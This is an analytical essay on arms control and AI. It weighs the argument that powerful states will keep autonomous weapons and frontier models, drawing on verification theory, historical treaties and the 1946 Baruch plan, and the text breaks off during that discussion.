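# Can dangerous AI be eliminated if powerful states keep their weapons?

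## The argument that powerful states will keep dangerous AI

Arms control is the practice of states limiting the weapons they develop, hold, deploy or use. Most limits are set by treaty, some by informal promises, and a few are tacit, with two rivals each holding back without signing anything. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a subject of arms control in 2014, when the members of a UN treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) began to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. The CCW decides by consensus, and in November 2026 its members, who still had no binding rules on these weapons, failed to agree even to start negotiating a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that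 Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

Results like that support the pessimistic argument that dangerous AI will remain because the most powerful states do not give up weapons that bring them an advantage, and nobody can make them. These are the states with the strongest armed forces and AI industries, chiefly the United States, China and Russia. Whether the argument works depends a good deal on what "dangerous AI" means and what would count as eliminating it.

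### Two kinds of dangerous AI

The phrase covers two technologies that have little in common physically.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This wording follows a US Department of Defense directive of November 2012, but states still disagree about the exact definition. *Frequently asked questions*, by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 campaigning and academic organisations, emphasises that after activation, the processing of sensor data determines what the weapon attacks, where and when. This definition excludes drones that find a target and then wait for a soldier's approval, and software that only recommends targets to officers.

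The simplest autonomous weapons need only a sensor, a small recognition model, and a cheap circuit board to run it on. When the Islamic State was strapping bombs to small drones, Time reported that hobby drones costing a few hundred dollars could already follow moving objects and avoid obstacles by themselves.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The fear is that such a model could lead to a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of human control over an AI system. Training one takes an enormous amount of compute, or calculation, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis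 and colleagues, 2025), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Developers need thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that can draw a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The fastest planned construction time for a data centre of that size is 12 months, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

People who treat the two as one thing go wrong quickly. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, repeat a contrast that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew in 2023: nuclear weapons are physical and need heavy infrastructure, whereas AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. That is about right for the software in a cheap drone. It is wrong for the training of frontier models, at least for now, since a gigawatt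 data centre is as physical as a uranium enrichment plant. (The finished model is another matter. It is a file, and whoever gets hold of it can copy it and run it on far less hardware than its training took.)

Both kinds are dual-use, meaning they have civilian as well as military uses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and think that a rule of "no AI" in war would be like one of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. The two kinds are also combined in practice. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have partnered with AI companies to build frontier models into military tools.

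### Nobody has it, nobody uses it, only a few have it

Elimination means that no state or group has the technology. Non-use is weaker, since states may have the weapon as long as none of them uses it. Non-proliferation stops more actors from getting a technology that some already have and keep. Treaties such as the landmine ban fall between elimination and non-use, because their members may not make or stockpile the weapon, though any of them could work out how to make it again.

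Much of the dispute comes from mistaking evidence about one of these goals for evidence about another. The nuclear arsenals of the United States and Russia are good evidence that elimination is hard, but not that non-use is hard, since no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

The goals also differ in how much verification they need, meaning how thoroughly parties to an agreement must be able to check that the others keep it. Sometimes a physical measurement is enough. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent of this detector. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their code, and the wreckage of either would not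 show whether a soldier had approved the strike, so even non-use is hard to check. Inspectors might be able to tell the drones apart by reading the code, but they could also learn from it how to defeat the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth count this among the standing obstacles to arms control, because the openness that would reassure a rival may also expose a state's weaknesses.

### The premises, and the gap between them and the conclusion

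The pessimistic argument is about elimination, and it runs as follows.

1. Powerful states keep weapons that give them a large military advantage.
2. AI gives a large military advantage.
3. No authority can compel the most powerful states to give up a weapon.
4. Therefore the elimination of dangerous AI is unlikely.

Support for the claim that states keep what works comes from history. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the failure to abolish nuclear weapons to their military value, and describe arms control as the exception among states. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), the American law professors Anderson and Waxman say more generally that when a weapon gives one side a great advantage, others who could benefit gradually adopt it too.

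AI's advantage is clearest where speed matters, as in shooting down missiles. The advantage from frontier models is more speculative. Scher and colleagues warn that whoever built and controlled a superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, might gain unrivalled economic, military or technological power. They intend this to cause alarm, but a general could also take it as a reason to develop the technology faster.

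The premise about compulsion is the most secure of the three. The UN Security Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto such measures. Finke considers a hypothetical agreement in which NATO's members and China cap the training of AI models but have no technical means of halting one another. Only minor material factors would then bind the great powers, and their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. Treaties also expire, as New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, did in February 2026. But the premise proves less than it seems to, because arms control between rivals has seldom relied on a higher authority. Scharre and Lamberth write that fear of retaliation in kind is what restrains armies in wartime.

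The main problem with the argument is that its conclusion does not follow from its premise. It would follow if powerful states always kept advantageous weapons, but they only tend to. States have mostly held back from using poison gas, for example, even though the threat of it alone forces enemy troops into masks, which slow them down and spoil their aim. A general tendency to keep powerful weapons therefore does not entail that states will keep dangerous AI.

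A defender might reply that gas never gave a *large* advantage. That may be true, but the defender needs a way to measure advantage without knowing which weapons states went on to keep. Otherwise "large advantage" just means "enough that states kept the weapon", and the premise is true by definition.

The premise about AI is also too broad, because AI is not a single weapon. A navy may find automatic missile defence indispensable but have little use for a machine that hunts individual people, so it could give up the second and lose little. Frontier models are an advantage to their owner only while the owner controls them. Scher and colleagues, who propose a halt, argue that a superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone. Governments that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop alongside their rivals. By the proposal's own account, neither the United States nor China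 was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

So the argument needs a further premise, roughly that powerful states value the AI in question more than anything they have given up before and have no adequate substitute for it. This is an empirical claim, and it could easily be true of cheap autonomous drones and false of superintelligence, or the other way round.

### Anderson and Waxman's case against a ban

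Anderson and Waxman were answering Human Rights Watch, which in November 2012 had called for a treaty against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. They argue that such weapons will arrive with or without a treaty, in steps too small to forbid. Warships already carry defences that fire at incoming missiles automatically, because people react too slowly. An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot, and one remedy is to cut the link and let the machine decide. Anderson and Waxman imagine an armed robot that scouts a town for an infantry team and gains autonomy gradually, so that no single step plainly makes it an autonomous weapon. At first it points out enemy weapons and a soldier decides whether to shoot. A later version shoots unless the soldier vetoes it. A still later one shoots by itself and asks permission only when it predicts civilian harm above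 a set level.

From this they argue that a treaty would fail. The states most likely to build and use the weapons would mostly ignore it. States that wanted a treaty could not agree on what to prohibit, because they would have to draw a line somewhere in that series of small steps. Even if they agreed, each would have a motive to cheat, and the dual-use technology would make cheating hard to prevent. A successful treaty might also do harm. Machines do not panic or take revenge, and may one day tell soldiers from civilians better than a frightened nineteen-year-old can, but a ban that covered research would keep anyone from finding out.

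They also argue that it would not help for the United States to abstain alone, because other countries are developing the same technology. A crude weapon that shoots at whatever is shooting is much easier to build than one that can weigh the harm to bystanders. American forces would then face these crude weapons in battle, and might need autonomous defences just to respond in time.

Anderson and Waxman also respond to four objections to autonomy itself. They argue that research is too young to support the forecast that machines will never be able to obey the laws of war. The second objection is that it is simply wrong to take human conscience out of the decision to kill. They grant that one either accepts this principle or does not, but they think moral judgment should depend on how reliably the weapon behaves, and they expect people used to driverless cars to come to agree. On accountability,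 they think the responsibility of armies and states protects civilians more than trials of individual soldiers do. The last objection is that safer weapons make war more tempting. They reply that refusing to protect people for this reason amounts to holding them hostage to put pressure on politicians.

Instead of a ban, the essay proposes applying the existing laws of war early, mainly two rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges its members to review the legality of new weapons. The essay recommends that the United States conduct such reviews from the design stage, publish its standards even where it must keep test results secret, settle common practice with its allies, and let wider norms grow from there. Early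 weapons could follow blunt rules, such as never firing when a person is within a certain distance of the target. The essay is wary even of a treaty that would only regulate the weapons, because one written too soon would be either quickly obsolete or too vague to matter.

The essay's forecast about which states would resist was good. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) lists Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States among the states that opposed a binding protocol in December 2021. The essay also called agreement on a definition of what to prohibit "unattainable", which now seems too strong. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), states and the International Committee of the Red Cross generally agreed by April 2025 on what an autonomous weapon broadly is. The campaign has an interest in saying so, and that agreement leaves open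 which autonomous weapons to forbid.

The essay's history is also evidence only that weapons bans tend to fail, which is a weaker claim than its conclusion that autonomous weapons are "inevitable". Early prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft eroded, but Anderson and Waxman concede that the ban on poison gas has held with considerable effectiveness. They also concede that many would call the landmine ban a success, though they describe it as very much an exception.

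Only some of their reasons apply to frontier models. The motive to cheat still applies, as does the worry about lost benefits, which are larger for a general-purpose technology. The difficulty about small steps mostly does not apply, because a limit on training can be a number that a training run either exceeds or does not.

### Three other positions

Scharre and Lamberth agree that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but think states could limit specific uses, much as they restricted particular products of the industrial age without giving up industry. Success would depend on how much states wanted the limit and how feasible it was.

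Stop Killer Robots wants states to negotiate a treaty in a forum where no state can block the others. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The campaign expects clear rules to set a standard even for states that do not join at first.

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to cap the scale of AI training and track the chips used for it. They consider this technically workable because the chips are expensive and specialised, and large-scale training requires many of them, but they admit that the political will does not yet exist.

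The sharpest disagreement is over whether a ban can work without the strongest states. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer criticize the campaign's strategy but accept that earlier campaigns won agreements against the interests of militarily advanced powers. If such agreements can change how states outside them behave, nobody needs to compel the strongest states, and the premise about compulsion is much weaker. Scharre and Lamberth side with the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who finds it hard to call a ban successful when the states that make or use the weapon have not ratified it. The chip proposal needs the two leading AI powers to agree first, so it cannot bypass the strongest states. But they would be forgoing something nobody has built yet, which may be easier than giving up a weapon their armies already rely on.

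## When states agree to limit weapons

In the pessimistic argument, military value decides whether states keep a weapon. According to a leading theory of arms control, the decision depends mostly on whether rivals can check on each other without giving away secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. They argue that rivals who can foresee how an arms race will end would do better to agree on that outcome and save the money. The usual explanation for why they do not is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a state that wants to be believed can let inspectors in, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse.

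### A deal without inspectors

Their model has two states, A and B, which repeatedly divide something both want. In each period, A either offers B a share or starts a conflict. "Conflict" covers invasion, sanctions and A's own arms build-up, since all are costly ways of holding B back. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to admit A's monitors and whether to accept. B then secretly decides whether to invest in a new weapon. If the investment fails, B has to try again. Once it succeeds, both states know, and B can demand a bigger share.

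With no deal in place B invests, because stronger states get better offers, and A either puts up with this or starts a conflict. Both outcomes are wasteful. Under a deal, A gives B a larger share for as long as A sees no sign of arming. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal can work without inspectors if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The right side is what B stands to gain by cheating, and the left side is what B risks losing.

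- δ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that gives the worth today of a payoff one period from now.
- λ is the chance that one period's investment produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded, using only its own spies, satellites and other intelligence.
- S is the surplus from the deal: the total value of the disputed goods, minus what A and B would each get if the deal collapsed.
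- k is the cost to B of one period's investment.
- W is what B can expect once it has the weapon.
- V is what B can expect if the deal collapses before it has the weapon.

The left side includes λ because A will notice a finished weapon, so B loses its reward whether A catches the weapon early or B finishes it.

Suppose, for illustration, that δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.1, S = 3 and W − V = 6. The right side is then −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 6 = 0.98. If A has a one-in-ten chance of noticing the investment (τ = 0.1), the left side is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) × 3 = 0.756, so B does better by cheating and the deal fails. The deal becomes workable once τ reaches about 0.20. Detection can be far from certain because A only has to make cheating unprofitable. If the weapon is worth more, so that W − V is 8, τ has to reach about 0.37.

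The same arithmetic shows why eliminating weapons is harder than limiting them. A few hidden bombs matter much more under a total ban than under a limit of a hundred, so a total ban requires closer monitoring. Dual-use technology also makes the condition harder to meet because it makes monitoring less effective. A's spies may see the forbidden activity and mistake it for a civilian one.

### What the inspectors learn

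If A's own intelligence is too poor, B can raise τ by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman prove that if the inspectors learn only whether B is arming, some deal is always possible, however valuable the weapon and however slowly A would respond to it. With good enough inspections, cheating by B would start the same race that would have happened without a deal, and A would be no further behind. Neither side therefore loses anything by trying a deal, and both save the cost of the race if the deal holds.

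This counts against the pessimistic argument, because a large military advantage does not by itself rule out a deal. The proof does assume that A has enough to offer in return for B's restraint, and that there are only two states. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when both sides can arm and monitor each other, but their model leaves out the problem of a third state that stays outside the deal and keeps arming.

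Real inspectors also learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty, such as where the air defences are. A might then prefer a conflict to keeping the deal. B might foresee this, throw the inspectors out and start arming. A deal with inspections therefore has to meet the earlier condition, with the inspectors' higher τ and with S and V adjusted for what they reveal, and a further one:

1 + δC − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

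C is what A could expect from a conflict in which it used the inspectors' knowledge. The terms from −k onwards are B's expected payoff from expelling the inspectors and arming, and the 1 is the current period's goods, which the two states have already divided. V is still what B gets if the deal collapses while B is closed to inspectors. The right side is the value of all the goods from now on, at one unit per period, or 10 when δ is 0.9. If the two states' expected gains from breaking the deal add up to more than 10, no division of the goods can give both of them enough to keep it.

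To continue the example, suppose the deal's collapse would lead to a conflict that left A with 6 and B with 1 and destroyed the other 3. W is then 7, and the left side is 2.88 + 0.9C. If the inspectors improve A's prospects from 6 to 6.5, the total is 8.73 and the deal survives. The detection chance it needs rises to about 0.29, because less surplus is left to reward B. If the inspectors improve A's prospects to 8.5, the total is 10.53 and no deal is possible, even if they would catch every violation.

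Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. It is severe when inspectors have to go everywhere because the forbidden weapon is small or looks civilian, and when a state keeps its other secrets in the same buildings. A dictatorship whose army runs the relevant factories has more to lose from inspections than a country where private firms own them and newspapers already report on them.

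### Iraq, battleships and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went to Iraq to confirm that it had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing the inspectors. American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide a weapons programme, and the office that concealed the programmes also handled his personal security. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites like these, and on captured tapes Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the latest request would endanger the regime.

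The case is strong because we now know that Iraq was not hiding weapons, which would otherwise be the obvious explanation. It is weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off. They assume that the United States wanted to overthrow Saddam largely because of the weapons. If it wanted him gone anyway, no amount of openness would have prevented the war.

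Between the world wars, the great powers limited their navies but not their armies or air forces. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and held back naval competition until the mid-1930s. Battleships were the pride of the strongest states, so the treaties show that such states sometimes limit a weapon that matters to them. Neither treaty provided for inspections, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of a new one before long "from one source or another".

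Aircraft factories, by contrast, could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, and countries with conscription had a large reserve of men to call up. Inspectors could have checked, as Allied inspectors had done in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit them. The Admiralty feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had run, which its First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

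In the Cold War, the trade-off came up in almost every negotiation between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear missiles and bombers in 1964 but signed a similar agreement, SALT I, in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which allowed American negotiators to drop their demand for inspectors. The satellites could detect launchers but not missiles, so the two sides limited launchers.

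Intermediate-range missiles were harder to deal with because trucks could move them at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that Soviet inspectors could visit its own stealth and radar plants. Coe and Vaynman report that people in Washington called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have opened even a Kellogg's cereal factory to inspection. The 1987 treaty on these missiles allowed more limited inspections, which were to end after a set period. Each side could visit declared sites and watch the gate of one factory. At the Soviet factory, a scanner detected banned missiles without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were mostly hiding disorder. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the general staff protested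 that foreigners would "see all that shame", but he lost the argument.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles in the two strongest states. But both kept long-range missiles that could reach the same targets, and the treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure covers everything spent in those races, including spending that clearly had causes other than the trade-off. For example, Coe and Vaynman's appendix records that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, which was reason enough for the Soviets to refuse it. Nobody has measured τ or C for a real rivalry, and Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was from what officials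 wrote and said at the time. Those statements are good evidence about motives, but they leave room for choosing the reading that fits the outcome.

### Which technologies are easy to check

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two dimensions to explain why the trade-off is severe for some technologies and mild for others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how its makers develop it, where and how its owners deploy it, and how fast they could convert one version into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely at a technology with poor distinguishability, and if it is also highly integrated, they see a lot else in the process.

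Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed over time and count as more than one case, for a total of 29. The last column of the table below applies their criteria to AI and is not part of their data.

| Type of technology | Cases coded by Vaynman and Volpe | What states managed to agree | AI, by extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, little integrated | Long-range rockets since 1970; space technology before 1970 | Limits with few problems of checking | None |
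| Indistinguishable, little integrated | Nuclear and chemical technology, and four others | Some agreements, either narrow or with intrusive inspections | None |
| Distinguishable, highly integrated | Warships, aircraft, artillery, and thirteen others | Many limits, checked by spying or restricted inspections | Large data centres, if a treaty caps all training |
| Indistinguishable, highly integrated (the "dead zone") | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970 | Almost nothing | Small autonomous drones; data centres, if a treaty forbids only military uses |

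Nuclear technology shows why both dimensions matter. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, but it is separate from the rest of the economy and the army, so states can let inspectors in without revealing much else.

A technology falls in the dead zone when it has both problems. Vaynman and Volpe's main example is the attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. Inspections might have resolved the dispute, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk". Talks failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The only agreement covering a dead-zone technology is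 the Biological Weapons Convention, and nobody has a reliable way to check whether states comply with it.

Vaynman and Volpe also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman. American satellites could already find the main Soviet rocket sites in 1962, but the same boosters and launch facilities served both the space programme and the missile force. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets still took off from large open sites, which made satellite pictures easier to interpret. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If better satellites made the agreement possible, governments should invest in sensors. If missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets, better sensors may do little for a technology whose civilian and military versions stay alike.

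The dead zone contains only five cases, and few governments probably ever wanted to limit one of them, motor vehicles. The pattern supports the theory but does not prove it. Vaynman and Volpe say that technology is one of several influences.

### Where AI falls on the grid

Drones moved into the dead zone when cheap commercial models spread. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to end up there too, because any sign of its purpose is in the source code and because AI is spreading through both armies and economies. They think limits on possessing it will fail, and that states should try to regulate behaviour instead.

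Small autonomous drones fit that forecast well, but the grid is misleading for larger autonomous weapons. It measures how easily military technology can be distinguished from civilian technology, and a fighter jet is easy to tell from an airliner. But a treaty on autonomous weapons has to distinguish between military aircraft that may differ only in their software. Vaynman and Volpe did not code that distinction, which is at least as hard to observe as the one they did code. Scharre and Lamberth add that inspections would help little, because a state could update the software after the inspectors left.

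States could get round this by limiting something visible instead. To prevent swarms of small drones that hunt people, for example, they could ban all small armed drones, however little software they carry. Cold War treaties similarly banned certain missiles outright because it was easier to check for a missile than for a nuclear warhead inside it. But armies would also have to give up remotely piloted drones of that size, which many of them now value highly.

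Vaynman and Volpe exclude components such as microprocessors and the means of production, so their data do not cover data centres. They note that most of the excluded technologies would count as indistinguishable and highly integrated. That description fits data centres under a treaty that allowed civilian AI and forbade military AI. A building that trains a model for hospitals looks the same from the outside as one that trains a model for an air force, and its operators can switch from one to the other by loading different software.

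A cap on all large training runs, civilian or military, would not need that distinction, because inspectors would only have to find out how much computing a site did. A gigawatt data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide and takes a long time to build. On that reading, large data centres belong with warships in the group that states have managed to limit through spying or tightly restricted inspections. The later proposals for checking chips are meant to make such inspections reveal less.

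Coe and Vaynman point out that the great powers between the world wars could have avoided having to tell army trucks from civilian ones by banning motor vehicles altogether. None of them would have accepted the loss of civilian vehicles. Whether states would accept a cap on AI training similarly depends on how much useful AI would require training above the cap.

### Wanting a limit in the first place

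Scharre and Lamberth ask both whether states want a limit, which they call desirability, and whether it can work, which they call feasibility. Desirability is a balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing, and the danger of making a crisis less stable or disrupting the social order. To be feasible, an agreement has to draw a clear line that armies can respect in battle, and states need some way of seeing whether others respect it. The fewer states the agreement needs, the better its chances.

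Two early attempts to limit weapons had very different results. Popes banned the use of the crossbow against Christians in 1097 and 1139. Knights hated it because it let a barely trained commoner kill them. But kings who disliked it had rivals who might use it, and within a few decades of the second ban it was common across Europe. Japan, however, largely gave up guns for about 250 years. The Tokugawa rulers, who unified the country in 1603, moved the gunsmiths to one city and bought almost all of the few guns they made. They could do this safely because they had defeated their rivals at home and faced no serious threat from abroad. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannon were more than two centuries old, and the country soon rearmed.

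The two kinds of dangerous AI differ most in how many parties would have to agree to a limit. Japan had needed only one government to agree. Many states and armed groups could build a simple autonomous drone, whereas a cap on frontier training could begin with the United States and China. The cap is also clearer, since it can be a single number. Desirability is harder to judge. Scharre and Lamberth warn that armies that expect AI to transform war will be reluctant to give up any use of it, and that people often understand how terrible a weapon is only after seeing it used.

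Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a limit. Coe and Vaynman consider military value an obstacle only when the parties cannot check on each other safely. If Scharre and Lamberth are right, the nuclear powers would keep their arsenals even if a perfect and harmless method of inspection existed. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that such a method would make a deal possible. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is consistent with both views, because it had safe inspections and also left both sides with good substitutes for the missiles.

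### Gray's objection and the Cold War treaties

The British-American strategist Colin Gray thought that arms control fails where it is needed, because the rivals who would benefit most from a limit are too hostile to agree on one. By the time they are friendly enough to agree, they hardly need it. In *House of Cards* (1992), he joked, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" Keith Payne quotes the line in his foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) and explains that for Gray arms control "must fail" between politically hostile states.

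Dodge supports this view with a century of American disappointments. She argues that the United States keeps to the letter and even the spirit of its treaties, while its adversaries ignore them when convenient and use them to hold back American programmes. After signing SALT I and a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, the Soviet Union greatly increased the number and power of its nuclear warheads.

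The usual reply is that the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties while they were enemies. They signed SALT I while American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. Dodge's example of the warheads is better evidence that the agreement was narrow than that it failed. It limited launchers, which satellites could count, and left each side free to put more warheads on its missiles. That is a poor result if the aim was to end the arms race, but Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict it.

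A defender of Gray can fairly answer that SALT I and the 1987 missile treaty both came when relations were improving. The end of the Washington treaty also helps his case, since Japan and Germany abandoned naval limits once their politics had changed. But relations cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some weapons and not others in the same political climate. In June 1979 they signed a second SALT agreement on missiles while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were getting nowhere. In 1987 they agreed to scrap a class of missiles, but their renewed talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

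Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that enemies can reach agreements because they are unsure of each other. A state that is confident its rival will cheat signs nothing. If a new leader or unrest then makes the rival harder to predict, a deal has at least some chance of holding, and the state may take the risk if inspections are strict. Friendlier states, which had relied on informal understandings, respond to the same kind of uncertainty by writing them down and adding light monitoring as a hedge.

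Vaynman opens with a meeting in a Miami hotel in September 1987, where Ronald Reagan's advisers argued about how much verification the missile treaty needed and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Reagan signed the treaty three months later. Vaynman thinks the doubts probably helped. The example could equally support Gray, since Mikhail Gorbachev's rise brought both uncertainty and better relations, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

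She also counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. The total includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and agreements between states on fairly good terms, so voluntary limits between enemies are even rarer. Part of Gray's point holds under her theory, because hostility blocks agreement as long as each side is sure of the other's bad faith. An American government certain that China would cheat on an AI treaty would have no reason to try one, but it would only have to become less certain to change its mind, even if it still did not trust China.

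## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

American and Soviet leaders first negotiated over nuclear weapons in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb and the two countries were no longer allies but not yet firm enemies. That January, the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states and asked it for proposals, including one for eliminating atomic weapons from national armaments. The United States offered to give up its bombs on certain conditions, but the talks had failed by the end of the year.

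### Why ownership looked safer than inspection

Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired a committee to prepare an American proposal, and the committee recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity and development agency, and J. Robert Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The other three were executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

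The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious idea they started from, that states would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check. Making fuel for power stations takes mostly the same steps as making material for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out the purpose of legal activities. Guarding a single diffusion plant, a type of factory that enriches uranium, would take about 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. They would also have to know as much as the people trying to fool them, or they might be looking for a factory "of whose principle of design and operation one has never heard". Few good scientists would want such a job, and the consultants expected it to attract the kind of man who had once joined the Prohibition squads. States would also keep competing for uranium, and their suspicion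 of one another would give each a reason to cheat.

The consultants proposed that a UN body called the Atomic Development Authority control the world's uranium and run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It would also do all the research on atomic explosives. Nobody else could legally do any of this. An inspector who found a government running its own uranium mine would not have to ask what the uranium was for, because the mine itself would be a violation, which the consultants called a "red light".

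The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits forming only in special geological conditions. The consultants therefore hoped that tight control of raw materials would make large-scale inspection of later stages of production unnecessary. They also thought that an authority doing its own research would attract better people than a police force would, and would be the first to notice new ways of making a bomb.

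National governments and companies would keep the activities that the consultants considered safe, such as medical research and some power reactors. These reactors would run on "denatured" fuel, which is mixed with another isotope to make it useless for bombs. Denaturing was the weakest part of the plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies this period for lessons about technologies such as AI, calls it a speculative fix that history has not borne out. Without it, the authority would have had to run the power reactors too, or inspect them much more closely.

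The authority's plants also had to be in some country, and it could not defend them against that country's army. The consultants proposed to spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one state seized those on its territory, others would have their own. The American delegate later estimated that a state could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. So the plan would have eliminated the bombs but left several states able to build new ones in about a year, and the others would have known when one of them started.

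### Who would go first

Barnard and colleagues left the timetable to negotiation, but they insisted that the authority's first job was to find and control uranium. It would take control of the American bombs, factories and weapons laboratory later. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the authority began work, and that the American government would decide when to stop. Barnard and colleagues wrote that if the plan broke down partway through, the United States would still be "in a favorable position".

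President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could normally veto such punishment, but Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters. Once control was in "effective operation" and the punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. He said a country would need more than words before it gave up "winning weapons".

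People now cite the plan in arguments about superintelligence. *you need to know about the baruch plan* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". That is a little unfair, since Baruch wanted the treaty to set out the stages, or at least the means of moving between them. But he did not say who would decide that control was adequate, and the Soviet Union could not know how much it would have to do before the Americans disarmed.

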